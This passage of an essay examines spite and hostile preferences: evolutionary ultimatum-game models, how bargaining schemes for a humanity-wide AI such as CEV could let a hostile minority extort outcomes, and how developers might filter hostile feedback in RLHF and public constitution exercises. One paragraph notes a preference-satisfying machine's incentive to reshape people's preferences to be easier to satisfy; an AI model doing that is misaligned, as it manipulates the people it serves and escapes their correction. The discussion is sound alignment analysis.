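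Forber and Smead then made players more likely to meet a type different from their own. When a responder refuses an unfair offer, the responder loses 10 and the proposer loses 90, so refusing leaves the responder's type relatively better off if the harm falls mostly on other types. When a responder refuses a fair offer, both players lose 50, so refusing never brings a relative advantage. Spiteful players can therefore displace those who make unfair offers and accept anything, while some players who make fair offers survive. The second set of results below adds a small rate of mutation, which gives a few players a random type in each generation.

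| Added chance of meeting a different type | Fair offers without mutation | Fair offers with mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 34% | 6% |
| 0.15 | 61% | 47% |
| 0.20 | 56% | 41% |
| 0.30 | 44% | 27% |

When the model includes mutation, only spite keeps fair offers common. The effect is limited because spiteful players still make unfair offers themselves, and fair offers become rarer again as the added chance rises above 0.15. Giving players a better chance of meeting their own type, which helps altruism evolve in other models, makes almost no difference.

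If the model is right about human history, it may explain why people refuse bad offers, and it suggests that a society with less spite might also see fewer fair offers. It doesn't show that satisfying spite is good, because a disposition can spread without making anyone's life better. Forber and Smead's equations imply that when the added chance is 0.15, populations that mix spiteful and fair players lose about a quarter of what they could have shared, because spiteful players refuse each other's offers. A population of players who make unfair offers and accept anything loses nothing, and its members earn the same as one another on average because everyone proposes half the time. Anyone who prefers the mixed population must already think that fair offers are worth a large loss.

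Spite in the model is also a pattern of behaviour rather than a wish. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* distinguishes evolutionary spite, in which harming non-relatives benefits the actor's own relatives, from psychological spite, and reports that examples of the evolutionary kind are extremely rare. Forber and Smead's players have no motives, so their success can't settle whether Bruno's motives deserve weight.

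How well the model fits human history is uncertain. Forber and Smead suggest that early humans' small groups may have produced some of the uneven mixing, because nobody in a group meets themselves. But when the unfair proposer keeps 90 per cent, this effect alone lets spiteful players start to spread only in groups of fewer than ten. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) argue that indiscriminate harm in small populations is selfish rather than spiteful, because it benefits the person who does it.

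Hostility plays a similar role in other models. *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* also finds that spite promotes fairness, and that altruism inhibits it, in populations of limited size. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2021) shows that people can come to harm others at their own expense when the network of who meets whom changes along with their behaviour. In *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2013), a dislike of having less than others evolves and leads people to pay to punish those who don't contribute to a common pot.

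Even if these models are right, they support letting people refuse bad offers, not giving their hostility extra weight. Fear of a refusal gives a proposer a reason to offer an even split, but an arbitrator who can already propose one doesn't make the split fairer by counting Bruno's spite. At h = 0.5, counting it in full would give him two thirds.

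## Negotiated aggregation for AI, and the power it can give to those who want to harm

The designers of an AI system that acted for everyone on Earth could take the arbitrator's role and decide which wishes deserve weight, or they could leave that decision to a negotiation among representatives of everyone affected. Under the best-known proposal for such a negotiation, people could gain power by wanting terrible things to happen to others, even though negotiation sounds fairer than letting the designers decide.

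### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, had thought longer and were closer to the people they wish they were, and that it should act only where those wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page on the idea, gives an example. A friend asks you for orange juice, but the fridge contains only lemonade, so you bring lemonade, because your friend would ask for it if they could see inside the fridge. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would do this for everybody at once. It would protect people from being killed, which nearly everyone would want, and let them choose their own pizza toppings.

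Yudkowsky expected the process to remove some hostility. In his example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred, but also that he thinks hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating people one day. CEV would therefore leave out his wish to kill Steve. Like Goodin's argument, this would not remove the hostility of a man who is content with his hatred.

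Under the 2004 essay's proposal, the AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent. These rules would help anyone whom others wanted to hurt. But Yudkowsky demoted them in the same essay because they might also make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design with a better one.

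### A parliament that expects a lottery

The essay didn't settle how an AI should combine wishes that still conflict. Arbital's answer came from a different problem, which is what one person should do when they don't know which moral theory is true. In a 2009 blog post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that such a person imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it seems. The delegates bargain and then vote.

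*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) first developed the idea in full. Its delegates bargain believing that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact the option with the most votes wins, and the delegates never find out. Believing in the lottery gives a majority a reason to bargain with small groups, because even a few votes seem to carry some chance of winning. An option that almost nobody supports is never chosen by chance, because no lottery is actually held.

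In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and favour the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about all animals, and 20 believe that eating pork is always wrong. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, because none strongly objects to it, though it is the first choice of only a few.

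Arbital's 2016 page applied Bostrom's model to CEV by giving the seats to people's extrapolated wishes instead of to moral theories. This was attractive because a minority could use most of its influence on the issue it cared about most. People who strongly opposed cruelty to animals could prevent it even if they were few, because hardly anyone else would gain much from it.

### How a wish to harm becomes a bargaining chip

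Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, pointed out that a minority can use the same influence to get harm done. A reader's review of the post illustrates the problem with five people, one of whom is a sadist who likes spanking. Suppose that cake is worth 1 to each of the other four and a hard spanking is worth −9. If a lottery picks one person's wish, each of the four has a four in five chance of cake and a one in five chance of a hard spanking, which is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. They would therefore agree to a mild spanking if it was no worse than −1. The sadist would agree too if he preferred a certain mild spanking to a one in five chance of a hard one. All five would then vote for the mild spanking, although in a simple majority vote the four could have chosen cake by four votes to one.

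Cederborg's own example has a tiny number of fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. To avoid the cycles that a series of votes can produce, the delegates vote only once, on what kind of AI should take over. The argument runs:

1. A fanatic's delegate believes that each vote for the maximum punishment has some chance of deciding the outcome, and so will vote for it unless offered something better.
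2. The fanatic would prefer a lesser punishment that was nearly certain to a tiny chance of the maximum.
3. If the maximum is bad enough, the heretics would also prefer the lesser punishment, because their delegates believe in the lottery too.
4. So nearly everyone votes for the lesser punishment, and it wins.

The fanatics aren't bluffing, so a rule against empty threats wouldn't stop them. There also don't need to be many of them. If one person in a billion is a fanatic and the maximum punishment is worth −1,000 billion to a heretic whose best outcome is worth 1, the lottery is worth about −999 to that heretic. As Cederborg says, the lesser punishment can be as bad as you like, provided that a clever AI could think of a far worse one.

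This last step assumes there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone. If nothing could be worse than −1 million, a one in a billion chance of it would lower a heretic's expected utility by only 0.001, and the fanatics would get almost nothing. People may well have such a limit, or may refuse to base their choices on tiny probabilities. But a limit keeps the fanatics from gaining much only if it is low compared with how rare they are, and nobody knows either number.

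Newberry and Ord argued that the parliament resists fanaticism, because a theory can't gain influence just by treating everything as extremely important. This holds for how much a theory cares about its own goals, but a delegate can still gain influence by wanting something that the other delegates would give up a lot to prevent. This matters less for Kira, who can give almost no weight to a moral theory that recommends torture, than for a parliament of all living people, which has to seat everyone regardless of what they want.

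### What 1 per cent of the population could demand

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to Arbital's page in 2023, and put figures on it. Suppose that 1 per cent of people are what he calls trolls, who sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else. Hell is worth −100 to each of the others, their best outcome is worth 1, and nothing at all is worth 0. (These numbers describe how a person would gamble. Someone who has them would choose nothing at all over a 99 per cent chance of the best outcome with a 1 per cent chance of hell.) The disagreement point is a random-dictator baseline, which for each of the others is worth

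0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would therefore accept an outcome worth 0, in which the trolls use all of the world's resources as they please but hurt no one. Yudkowsky concluded that the trolls could "steal the entire future". The calculation also overstates the value of the baseline, because it assumes that the other 99 per cent all want the same thing. If they disagree, drawing one of them at random is worth less than 1 to the rest, and the trolls can demand more.

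But this is the most the trolls could demand, and they might get less. How much they get depends on how the delegates share the gains from agreeing, which the parliamentary model doesn't specify. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the parliament as a bargaining problem, and Nash's solution, extended to many parties, is an obvious candidate for dividing the gains.

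In this example, one of 100 people is a troll. The troll values hell for the others at 1, having all the resources for harmless purposes at 0.5, and the others' favourite outcome at 0. The last column replaces the lottery with a baseline of zero, where nothing happens if the people fail to agree.

| Value of hell to the others | Value of the lottery to the others | Troll's share of resources, lottery baseline | Troll's share, zero baseline |
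|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −0.01 | 3% | 1% |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | 12% | 1% |
| −5,000 | −49.01 | 52% | 1% |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | 100% | 1% |

Someone who wanted the resources just as much but wished nobody any harm would get 1 per cent under either baseline. So at Yudkowsky's figures, the wish to harm triples the troll's share, which is unfair but still leaves almost everything to others. As hell gets worse, the share rises until the troll has everything. With a baseline of zero, the severity of the harm makes no difference, because failing to agree no longer risks causing it.

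A troll who cares only about other people's losses is harder to deal with, because the others have nothing else he wants. If each unit they lose is worth the same to him, whatever makes them better off makes him worse off, so the only possible agreement is one worth exactly as much as the baseline. Under the lottery, that leaves the others with −0.01 if hell is worth −100, and −99.01 if it is worth −10,000. With a baseline of zero, they get 0 in both cases. This is much better than −99.01, but they still lose everything they could have gained, because a single troll can block any agreement.

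The zero baseline isn't always better for the others. If hell were worth only −10, the lottery would be worth 0.89 to them, so the purely hostile troll could hold them to 0.89 under the lottery baseline, compared with 0 under the zero baseline. The two baselines are equally good when hell is 99 times as bad as the best outcome is good. People seem able to suffer much more intensely than they can enjoy themselves, which favours the zero baseline. If future minds could be as happy as they could be miserable, the lottery would do little damage.

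Yudkowsky said the objection was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

### Allowing only changes that leave nobody worse off

One suggested fix is to let the delegates still bargain as if by lottery, but vote only for Pareto improvements, here meaning changes that leave nobody worse off than if no such AI existed. This would rule out hell, which would make its victims worse off.

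Cederborg argued in 2025 that every other option would be ruled out too. Suppose Bob believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that a world governed by an AI that fails to do so is worse than a world without one. Dave is a heretic who doesn't want to be punished. If the AI punishes Dave, he is worse off than he would be without it, and if it doesn't, Bob is. Two such people are enough to rule out every option, even if billions of others would benefit.

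The argument is valid if Bob's objection is absolute. Ordinary hostility is weaker, and an AI that controlled enormous resources could compensate people for it. But compensation rewards people for being hostile, and the most hostile people who can still be compensated gain the most. Suppose Bruno lives in a town of 200 and has a hostility weight of 0.01 towards each of the other 199 people. If an AI gives each of them 100 units, he loses 199 units of satisfaction, so he must receive at least 199 units, about twice what each of the others gets. At a weight of 0.1, he must receive at least 1,990.

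The obvious response is to judge improvements by people's own welfare, which means setting λ to zero when deciding who is worse off. Bob would then have no veto as long as the AI left his own life no worse. Cederborg answers that Bob may be objecting to an unethical AI deciding humanity's future, rather than to Dave's happiness as such. Many decent people would object to that too, though they would disagree with Bob about what is unethical. A test based on own welfare ignores all of these objections. That is a real drawback, but if moral objections can veto an AI, two people with opposite objections can leave everyone with nothing.

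### Dropping the lottery

If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, a group of 1 per cent could threaten nobody, because the other 99 per cent would vote for their favourite outcome and get it. But Bostrom's lottery was meant to prevent a different danger. Without it, as Cederborg points out, any majority that voted together, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else. The danger would then come from a mildly hostile 51 per cent instead of a few fanatics.

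The lottery could include only options that had at least, say, 5 per cent of the votes before bargaining began. This would shut out the 1 per cent of trolls, but also the small groups that the lottery was meant to protect. It would also fail badly if trolls passed the threshold. If they made up 6 per cent of the population, Yudkowsky's lottery would be worth −5.06 to the others.

Yudkowsky's abandoned rule, that preventing something takes less agreement than doing it, looks more promising. Trolls would have far too little support to create a hell, and a 51 per cent majority would have too little to harm a determined 49 per cent. However, small groups could also block changes that nearly everyone needed, and a purely hostile group would be glad to do so. Such a group would still have to be large enough to meet the threshold for blocking, whereas the Pareto rule gives a veto to a single person.

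Even with that rule, large majorities would remain a danger. Yudkowsky admitted in 2004 that if 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity agreed, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He declined to add a bill of rights because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. That risk is a better reason to let people revise the list later than to have no list, since a victim would probably prefer seven sound rights and three mistaken ones to none.

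### Ignoring wishes about other people

Cederborg traces the problem to the fact that, with any AI built to do what a group wants, one person among billions has practically no influence on which preferences about her the AI adopts. Cederborg proposes that the AI count a preference about a person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of counting it.

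This rule works well in Yudkowsky's example, where a troll drawn as dictator could no longer choose hell, only a harmless use of the resources that is worth 0 to the others. The lottery would then be worth 0.99 to them, and under Nash's solution the troll's share would fall back to 1 per cent. The rule also keeps loving preferences while removing spiteful ones, as Harsanyi did in 1977. The AI doesn't have to prove that a wish is malicious, because it leaves out any wish about Steve that fails both tests.

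But people can want catastrophic things without wanting anything about Steve. Yudkowsky's description of trolls included people whose aims merely happen to be disastrous for others. A man might want the whole Earth under water for the sake of the whales, and have no feelings about who drowns. His wish is about whales, so the rule still counts it. If 1 per cent of people shared his wish, and its fulfilment was worth −100 to everyone else, the lottery would again be worth −0.01 to them. So although the rule removes the advantage of being hostile, people who are indifferent to other people's ruin keep theirs.

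The designers would also have to decide which wishes are "about" someone. If every wish that affected Steve needed his approval, he could stop his neighbours from building a house, and nearly any use of resources could be blocked in the same way because it would affect somebody. If only wishes that mention him needed it, the fanatics could ask for a world in which every heretic suffers, without naming anyone. A workable rule has to cover wishes that aim at what happens to a person, alone or as a member of a group, but not every wish that affects them.

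Under such a rule, Elena's wish to see her attacker suffer wouldn't count, because it is about him, it doesn't express concern for his well-being, and he would presumably object to it. As when λ is zero, the AI could restrain him only to keep people safe, though a very capable AI might do this without a prison. People who believe that criminals deserve punishment would have a further complaint, that the rule gives a criminal a veto over his own sentence.

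How much of a veto the attacker has depends on what "would approve" means. If it refers to what he says at his trial, he will approve of very little. If it refers to what he would accept after the kind of reflection described in CEV, he might agree that a society needs fair penalties and that his own case is no exception. That would allow some punishment, but only of offenders who would repent on reflection, so a committed sadist could not be punished.

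Cases involving parents test the other half of the rule. A mother who wants her six-year-old son vaccinated is concerned for his well-being, so her wish counts even if he screams. A father who wants his grown-up daughter to take over the family farm because he can't bear to see it sold is thinking of himself, so his wish counts only if she would approve. Both results seem right. The rule is harder to apply when a parent is sincere but mistaken. A father may beat his son because he believes it will make the boy a better man. If sincere concern is enough, the rule must count his wish, and also the wish of a fanatic who believes that torment will save a heretic's soul. If the treatment must really be good for the person, the AI needs a theory of what is good for people, which CEV was supposed to work out from their own wishes.

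Small children make it hard to rely on approval instead. Yudkowsky raised this problem when explaining why CEV shouldn't begin by giving each individual their own wish. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult human, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's mind might turn the baby into something very strange. He imagined someone checking the AI's plans and finding "weeping and bereft parents" among the results. Cederborg's rule handles this case better, because it counts the parents' concern whether or not the baby would approve. But this leaves children most exposed to adults who harm them out of love.

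### Whether fanatics would change their minds

Defenders of CEV can reply that these examples describe people as they are now. Perhaps nobody would want anyone else tormented after learning all the facts and reflecting for a very long time. Hatred often rests on a false belief, or on feelings that the person would be ashamed to discover. Arbital's page gives the example of someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of goodness, but would change their mind if they saw how much of their motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them.

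Reflection would probably remove a good deal of hostility, and under the lottery every troll who changes his mind helps. If reflection changed the minds of 99 per cent of Yudkowsky's trolls, leaving one person in 10,000, the lottery would be worth about 0.99 to everyone else. But if hell were worth −10,000 instead of −100, the lottery would be worth slightly less than 0. Under the Pareto rule, partial success doesn't help, because one person like Bob who hasn't changed his mind can block everything.

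We also have little reason to expect complete success. Bob's demand for punishment may be a basic value rather than a mistake. Many people hold milder versions of his beliefs that some people deserve to suffer and that failing to punish them is a serious wrong, and learning more facts needn't remove either belief. If the designers adjusted the extrapolation until Bob came out harmless, they would be removing his preference while claiming that he had given it up himself. Yudkowsky warned against something similar in 2004, saying that anyone who tampers with CEV to make it come out right may as well abandon it.

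### Agreement or goodness

A more radical reply is that it is a mistake to look for something everyone can agree to. If tormenting heretics is wrong, the designers could leave out the fanatics' wish to do it, as Harsanyi would, instead of building a parliament and then searching for rules that happen to defeat that wish.

Yudkowsky considered having an AI extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred. He objected that the judgement that compassion is better than hatred also comes from human minds, so it is safer to extrapolate that judgement than to fix one programmer's version of it forever. He also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the first powerful AI, as they might if its makers programmed in their own morality. The first argument has some force for disputed questions, but much less for torture, where the risk of being wrong about what is good seems smaller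 than the risk of a negotiation that rewards people who ask for torture.

Arbital's page describes a compromise in case most people turn out to be selfish enough to enslave artificial minds. The AI first works out what everyone's extrapolated wishes would produce. It then uses the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to approve or reject the whole result, without changing any details. If the result is rejected, the AI starts again, leaving out the parts of people that would act without concern for others if they had unchecked power. It checks the new result against the contributors' extrapolated wishes in the same way, and shuts down if that result is also rejected.

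This would probably stop Cederborg's fanatics, since contributors who were heretics themselves would reject a world of lesser punishments. People whose own rule is to ignore others when they can would also have little basis to complain about being ignored. But the second round might leave out only Bruno's spite, as Harsanyi proposed, or his entire vote, depending on how finely the AI divides a mind. The safeguard also depends on the contributors, who could approve a terrible result if they were hostile to the same people as the majority.

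The wish to avoid conflict doesn't support the random-dictator baseline. A comment on Arbital's page points out that an agreement meant to prevent a struggle over AI would give each person enough influence to keep them from defecting. It would therefore favour researchers, investors and regulators over people with no power to disrupt the project. By that standard, eight fanatics who could never build a hell on their own have no bargaining power, but the imaginary lottery gives them some. Others might, however, have to make concessions to a hostile government with its own AI programme, just as an arbitrator has to offer Bruno more than half when he would otherwise walk out.

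## How AI developers could detect and treat hostile preferences

Developers who decide that an AI system should ignore hostile wishes still have to identify them from what people say and do. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. These machines start out uncertain about what people want and learn it mainly from how people behave. If such a machine watched Bruno, it would learn that he wants Anna to be poorer, and its designers would have to decide what it should do about that preference.

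### Why envy is harder than sadism

In this model, a person's utility is their own intrinsic well-being plus a "caring factor" times the other person's. A caring factor of −0.5 is equivalent to a hostility weight of 0.5. Following Harsanyi, Russell proposes that machines ignore sadism and malice. He describes this as putting a "(cautious) thumb on the scales of justice".

Russell's proposal removes more than Ng's would. Intrinsic well-being covers things such as shelter, warmth and safety, which people want regardless of how anyone else's life goes. Bruno's pleasure at Anna's losses therefore belongs to the caring term and is removed with it, whereas Ng would still count it. The proposal also covers revenge, which Russell treats as a form of malice. He accepts that revenge helps keep a community's members in line, but thinks a policy of deterrence and prevention, which weighs the harm to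 the wrongdoer against the benefit to everyone else, would work as well.

Even if a machine ignores hostile preferences, it still counts positive caring factors, so kind people can end up worse off than hostile ones. Suppose Anna has a caring factor of 0.5 towards Bruno, and he has one of −0.5 towards her. If the machine adds up both utilities, his well-being has a weight of 1.5 and hers has 0.5. If it ignores his hostility, her weight rises to 1, but his is still 1.5. Russell discusses a similar case with a selfish person in Bruno's place, and answers that someone who cared that much would be at peace with the result, as a parent would be with a newborn daughter. His answer is less convincing when the other person is hostile to her.

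Russell worries more about envy and pride (enjoyment of being ahead) than about sadism, because he thinks they are much more common. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and a child in a flood, but said he was happy because his neighbour had lost even more. This second-hand story is weak evidence, but participants in the money-burning experiments were also more hostile towards people who were ahead.

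Let C be how much Bruno cares about Anna, E his envy and P his pride. If b and a are now their levels of well-being, the formula in the book's endnotes becomes

Bruno's utility = b + C × a − E × (a − b) + P × (b − a)

= (1 + E + P) × b + (C − E − P) × a

Envy and pride reduce the weight on Anna's well-being just as sadism would. Russell's lecture slides, *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), therefore list them with sadism among the preferences to "zero out". The book also discusses giving them little or no weight, but more tentatively, for three reasons.

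A machine may be unable to separate envy from caring by observing people's choices. Suppose Bruno has a caring factor of 0.5 and an envy weight of 0.2, so he puts a weight of 1.2 on his own well-being and 0.3 on Anna's. Another man has a caring factor of 0.25 and no envy, so he puts 1 on his own and 0.25 on hers. Both value four units for Anna as much as one for themselves, so they make the same choices in every situation. But if the machine ignores envy, it should treat Bruno as putting 0.5 on her well-being and the other man as putting 0.25.

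This result depends on the formula, which Russell calls somewhat oversimplified, because it makes envy reduce Bruno's concern for Anna even when he is ahead. If his envy stopped once he caught up, he would put a weight of 1 on his own well-being and 0.5 on hers when ahead. He would then give up one unit to bring her two, while the other man would still want her to gain four. A machine that observed both men ahead and behind could then tell them apart. It couldn't if Bruno also had a pride weight of 0.2, because pride would have the same effect when he was ahead as envy has when he is behind.

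The second reason is that envy and pride are so common that ignoring them could have large effects. The third, that they may be essential to self-esteem, is difficult to fit into the model. If the damage to Bruno's self-esteem when Anna overtakes him counts as part of his intrinsic well-being, much of his envy counts after all. If it doesn't, the machine ignores something that may matter a great deal to how his life goes.

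People also tend to envy what they can see. Suppose Anna works long hours to buy a car. The car raises her well-being by 10 units, but the work lowers it by 12. She is worse off by 2, so by the formula Bruno should envy her less. But he sees only the car, and envies her more. To predict his envy, a machine would need data on what he notices as well as on Anna's well-being.

People's behaviour can also make them look more hostile than they are. In one of Russell's examples, an angry, frustrated woman slaps a ten-year-old and may regret it at once. He thinks a machine should usually attribute this to a loss of self-control rather than to a wish to hurt the child.

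A machine might try to make hostile preferences rarer instead of ignoring them. Russell considers social and educational reforms, perhaps carried out with machines' help, that would make people more altruistic and less sadistic, proud and envious. He finds this tempting but recommends "extreme caution". A machine that satisfies preferences already has an incentive to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy, and allowing it to improve people would make such changes harder to prevent. His later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, still lists the preferences of evil individuals and the desire for relative advantage among the unsolved problems.

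### What a rater's choice can mean

Developers of language models commonly use a more direct method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare answers to a question, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind of answer the raters choose.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of preference that such a choice might represent. A welfare preference concerns only the rater's own welfare. An all-things-considered preference is about what is good overall, including social and moral considerations. An elicited preference is whatever the training procedure collects, and it need not match either of the others. In their example, developers ask people whether they would enjoy a system that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are useful evidence about what they would enjoy, but they might also think the system wrongs the authors.

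Spite doesn't fit neatly into the first two categories. Bruno can want Anna to lose even if he gains nothing and doesn't think her loss makes the world better. His wish is still part of his all-in preference and can affect his choices as a rater.

Suppose raters see two answers to a question about a planned hostel for refugees. One sets out the arguments and the other mocks the refugees. A rater who chooses the second might find it funnier, think it more accurate, or want to see refugees humiliated. The training data would be the same in each case. As with a refusal in the ultimatum game, the motive can't be inferred from the choice alone. A developer who wanted to set λ to zero would need to know which part of the preference was hostile.

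Instructions to raters can help keep hostile preferences out of training. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers usually ask raters to judge answers by standards such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, not to say what they personally want. A conscientious rater might then leave their dislikes out. But raters without ill will can still do harm. If most of them don't notice that an answer demeans a minority, a system trained on their judgements will probably produce more such answers, and dismissing the few spiteful raters won't prevent this.

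Russell argues that well-designed machines would not behave like the people they observe, even if they were learning the preferences of sadistic demons. He is right about the machine's own goals, but a machine that counted the demons' preferences in full would still carry out their wishes. His argument is even less reassuring for systems trained on raters' choices, because those choices directly shape what the system does. Macé and colleagues therefore suggest filtering out human feedback that could select for spite.

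### From choosing participants to limiting answers

A developer can act before collecting any such feedback by choosing whom to ask and what to ask. Later it can decide which submissions to admit, how to combine votes, and what the finished system must refuse to do. Two public exercises illustrate these decisions.

In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. The participants used Polis, an online platform where large groups can deliberate with the help of machine learning (Anthropic, 2023). According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the aim was to turn the public's preferences into a written "constitution" and then train a language model to follow it.

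The participants roughly matched the adult population by age, gender, income and geography. Such a sample is fair in one sense, but it contains the population's dislikes in the same proportions and includes few members of any small group. If 2 per cent of raters belong to a minority and five raters chosen at random judge each answer, about nine in ten answers will have no judge from that minority.

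Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing more raters from the people an answer could harm, partly because they know more about the harm. When raters disagree strongly, a developer might even give all the weight to the person who objects most. That would have protected Anna from 150 neighbours who mildly disliked her. But it also lets anyone veto an answer by claiming to be very upset, which a spiteful person can easily do.

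In the second exercise, participants gave rankings instead of rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to sensitive questions. Each person saw between 5 and 20 questions, with four answers to each. Three answers represented different realistic opinions, and the fourth came from the model GPT-4o. OpenAI then compared the participants' views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

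With a fixed set of answers, participants can vote for cruelty only if one of the answers is cruel. But they can still rank the four answers in any order and for any reason, including hostile ones. Participants also explained their rankings and wrote their own criteria, and either could express a hostile wish. The explanations can help developers detect hostility because they are the only part of the data in which people give their reasons.

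In the 2023 exercise, people could vote on existing rules or add their own, so the organisers had far more material. According to Anthropic, participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 per person. The company used these to produce a constitution of 75 principles. OpenAI also made the final decisions. Its researchers, sometimes with the help of a reasoning model, turned participants' rankings and explanations into proposed changes to the Model Spec. The company then adopted some, deferred others, and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

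Internal review can stop a hostile proposal that has wide support. OpenAI's reviewers considered risks that people could not see by ranking single answers, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation. But a company can also use review to reject proposals it finds inconvenient, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a proposal was rejected for that reason or because it was cruel. Publishing the submissions and the reasons for rejecting them would help. OpenAI has published its dataset of participants' responses.

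Developers also have to combine the votes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that standard training on many raters' choices is equivalent to the Borda count, which gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks another answer below it. Suppose 51 of 100 raters rank a mocking answer first, a fair one second and an evasive one last. The other 49 rank the fair answer first, the evasive one second and the mocking one last.

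| Answers and votes | Fair answer | Mocking answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fair and mocking answers | 49 | 51 | Not included |
| All three, with honest votes | 149 | 102 | 49 |
| All three, if the 51 put the fair answer last | 98 | 102 | 100 |

With only the mocking and fair answers, the mocking one wins, because a Borda count between two options is a simple majority vote. Adding the evasive answer lets the fair one win, because most of the majority still prefer the fair answer to the evasive one. So the choice of answers to show can determine whether a narrow majority gets its way.

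Developers could also require support from people who usually disagree. In 2023 the Polis software identified two opinion groups, although Anthropic found high consensus on most statements. Requiring a majority in each group would stop either one from imposing its dislikes on the other, but it wouldn't protect a third group that both disliked.

Limits on what the system may do are the last safeguard, and they work even if hostility has got past every earlier filter. The first of the 75 principles was to choose the response that is "least dangerous or hateful". OpenAI arranges the rules in its Model Spec in a hierarchy, and says that it is less likely to adopt public proposals for the higher levels, especially those that apply across its whole platform. This gives the highest rules some of the protection that rights have against a majority. The protection isn't permanent, because OpenAI continues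 to revise the document in response to use and feedback, as *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced more freedom for users while keeping guardrails against real harm.

These limits can apply to acts without anyone judging motives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant might refuse to harm others directly, and might try to dissuade a user who wishes harm out of anger. Suppose Tomas, the overcharged tenant, asks for help with a complaint to the housing authority. The assistant can help him even if he is furious and hopes the landlord suffers. If he asks where the landlord's children go to school so he can frighten the family, it should refuse, even though the landlord did overcharge him.

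### A hostile rule in neutral words

People who want to hurt a group don't have to say so. Suppose the town of 200 runs a public AI assistant in two languages, one spoken by 150 residents and the other by 50. Many in the larger group want life to be harder for the smaller one. They propose that the assistant reply only in the majority's language, "so that its answers are consistent". If the town dropped the second language, each of the 150 would gain 0.2 units and each of the 50 would lose 4 units.

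| Filter | Does it stop the rule? |
|---|---|
| Asking a sample that matches the town | No, three quarters of the sample speak the majority language |
| Asking only what people want for themselves | No, each majority speaker really does save 0.2 units |
| Rejecting hateful submissions | No, the proposal insults nobody |
| Holding a majority vote | No, it passes by 150 to 50 |
| Adding up effects on own welfare | Yes, a gain of 30 units is less than a loss of 200 |
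| Requiring a majority in each language group | Yes |
| Refusing requests to harm somebody | No, no user asks for harm |

The filters that check for hostile motives or hostile words all miss the rule. The filters that catch it check how it would affect people, or require the agreement of those affected. The approval requirement that Cederborg proposed for wishes about a person might also miss the rule, because the rule is, on its face, about an assistant rather than any person.

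A developer could try to uncover people's motives by removing the honest reason for their preference. Suppose the town offers to pay every majority speaker 0.2 units from another budget if the second language stays. People who cared only about the saving would now be indifferent. Those who still want to drop the language may want the minority to lose, but they may also sincerely believe that a town does better with one common language. And anyone who guesses the purpose of the offer can hide their motive by accepting it.

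When a developer turns rankings into general rules, the procedure can accidentally disguise a hostile preference. Suppose many participants rank answers in the minority's language last because they dislike the people who speak it. A model looking for a pattern might propose that the assistant should "use one language consistently", a rule that shows no trace of the dislike. OpenAI tried a method in which a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement with participants' rankings. This rule would pass that test because it predicts the rankings correctly. Participants' written explanations might reveal the problem, but only if they were candid.

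### When people misstate what they want

Filters that depend on people's reports give them a reason to lie. In the Borda example, the majority can make the mocking answer win by pretending to like the fair answer least. This takes a lot of coordination, since at least 48 of the 51 have to do it. Paid raters who work separately and never learn the result have little opportunity or reason to try, while members of a political movement who answer a public consultation have more of both.

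Adding up reported gains and losses is easier to exploit. The language rule fails because the 150 majority speakers gain only 30 units in total. If each claims to gain 1.4 units instead of 0.2, the reported total is 210, which exceeds the minority's 200. The minority can exaggerate too, and the result then depends on who exaggerates more.

A better defence is to check the effects without asking people about them. The town knows what the second-language service costs to run, so it can work out that dropping it would save each majority speaker only 0.2 units. The minority's loss is harder to estimate, but the town could find out how many people use the service and what they would have to pay for translation. It would still have to rely on people's reports for hidden or psychological effects.

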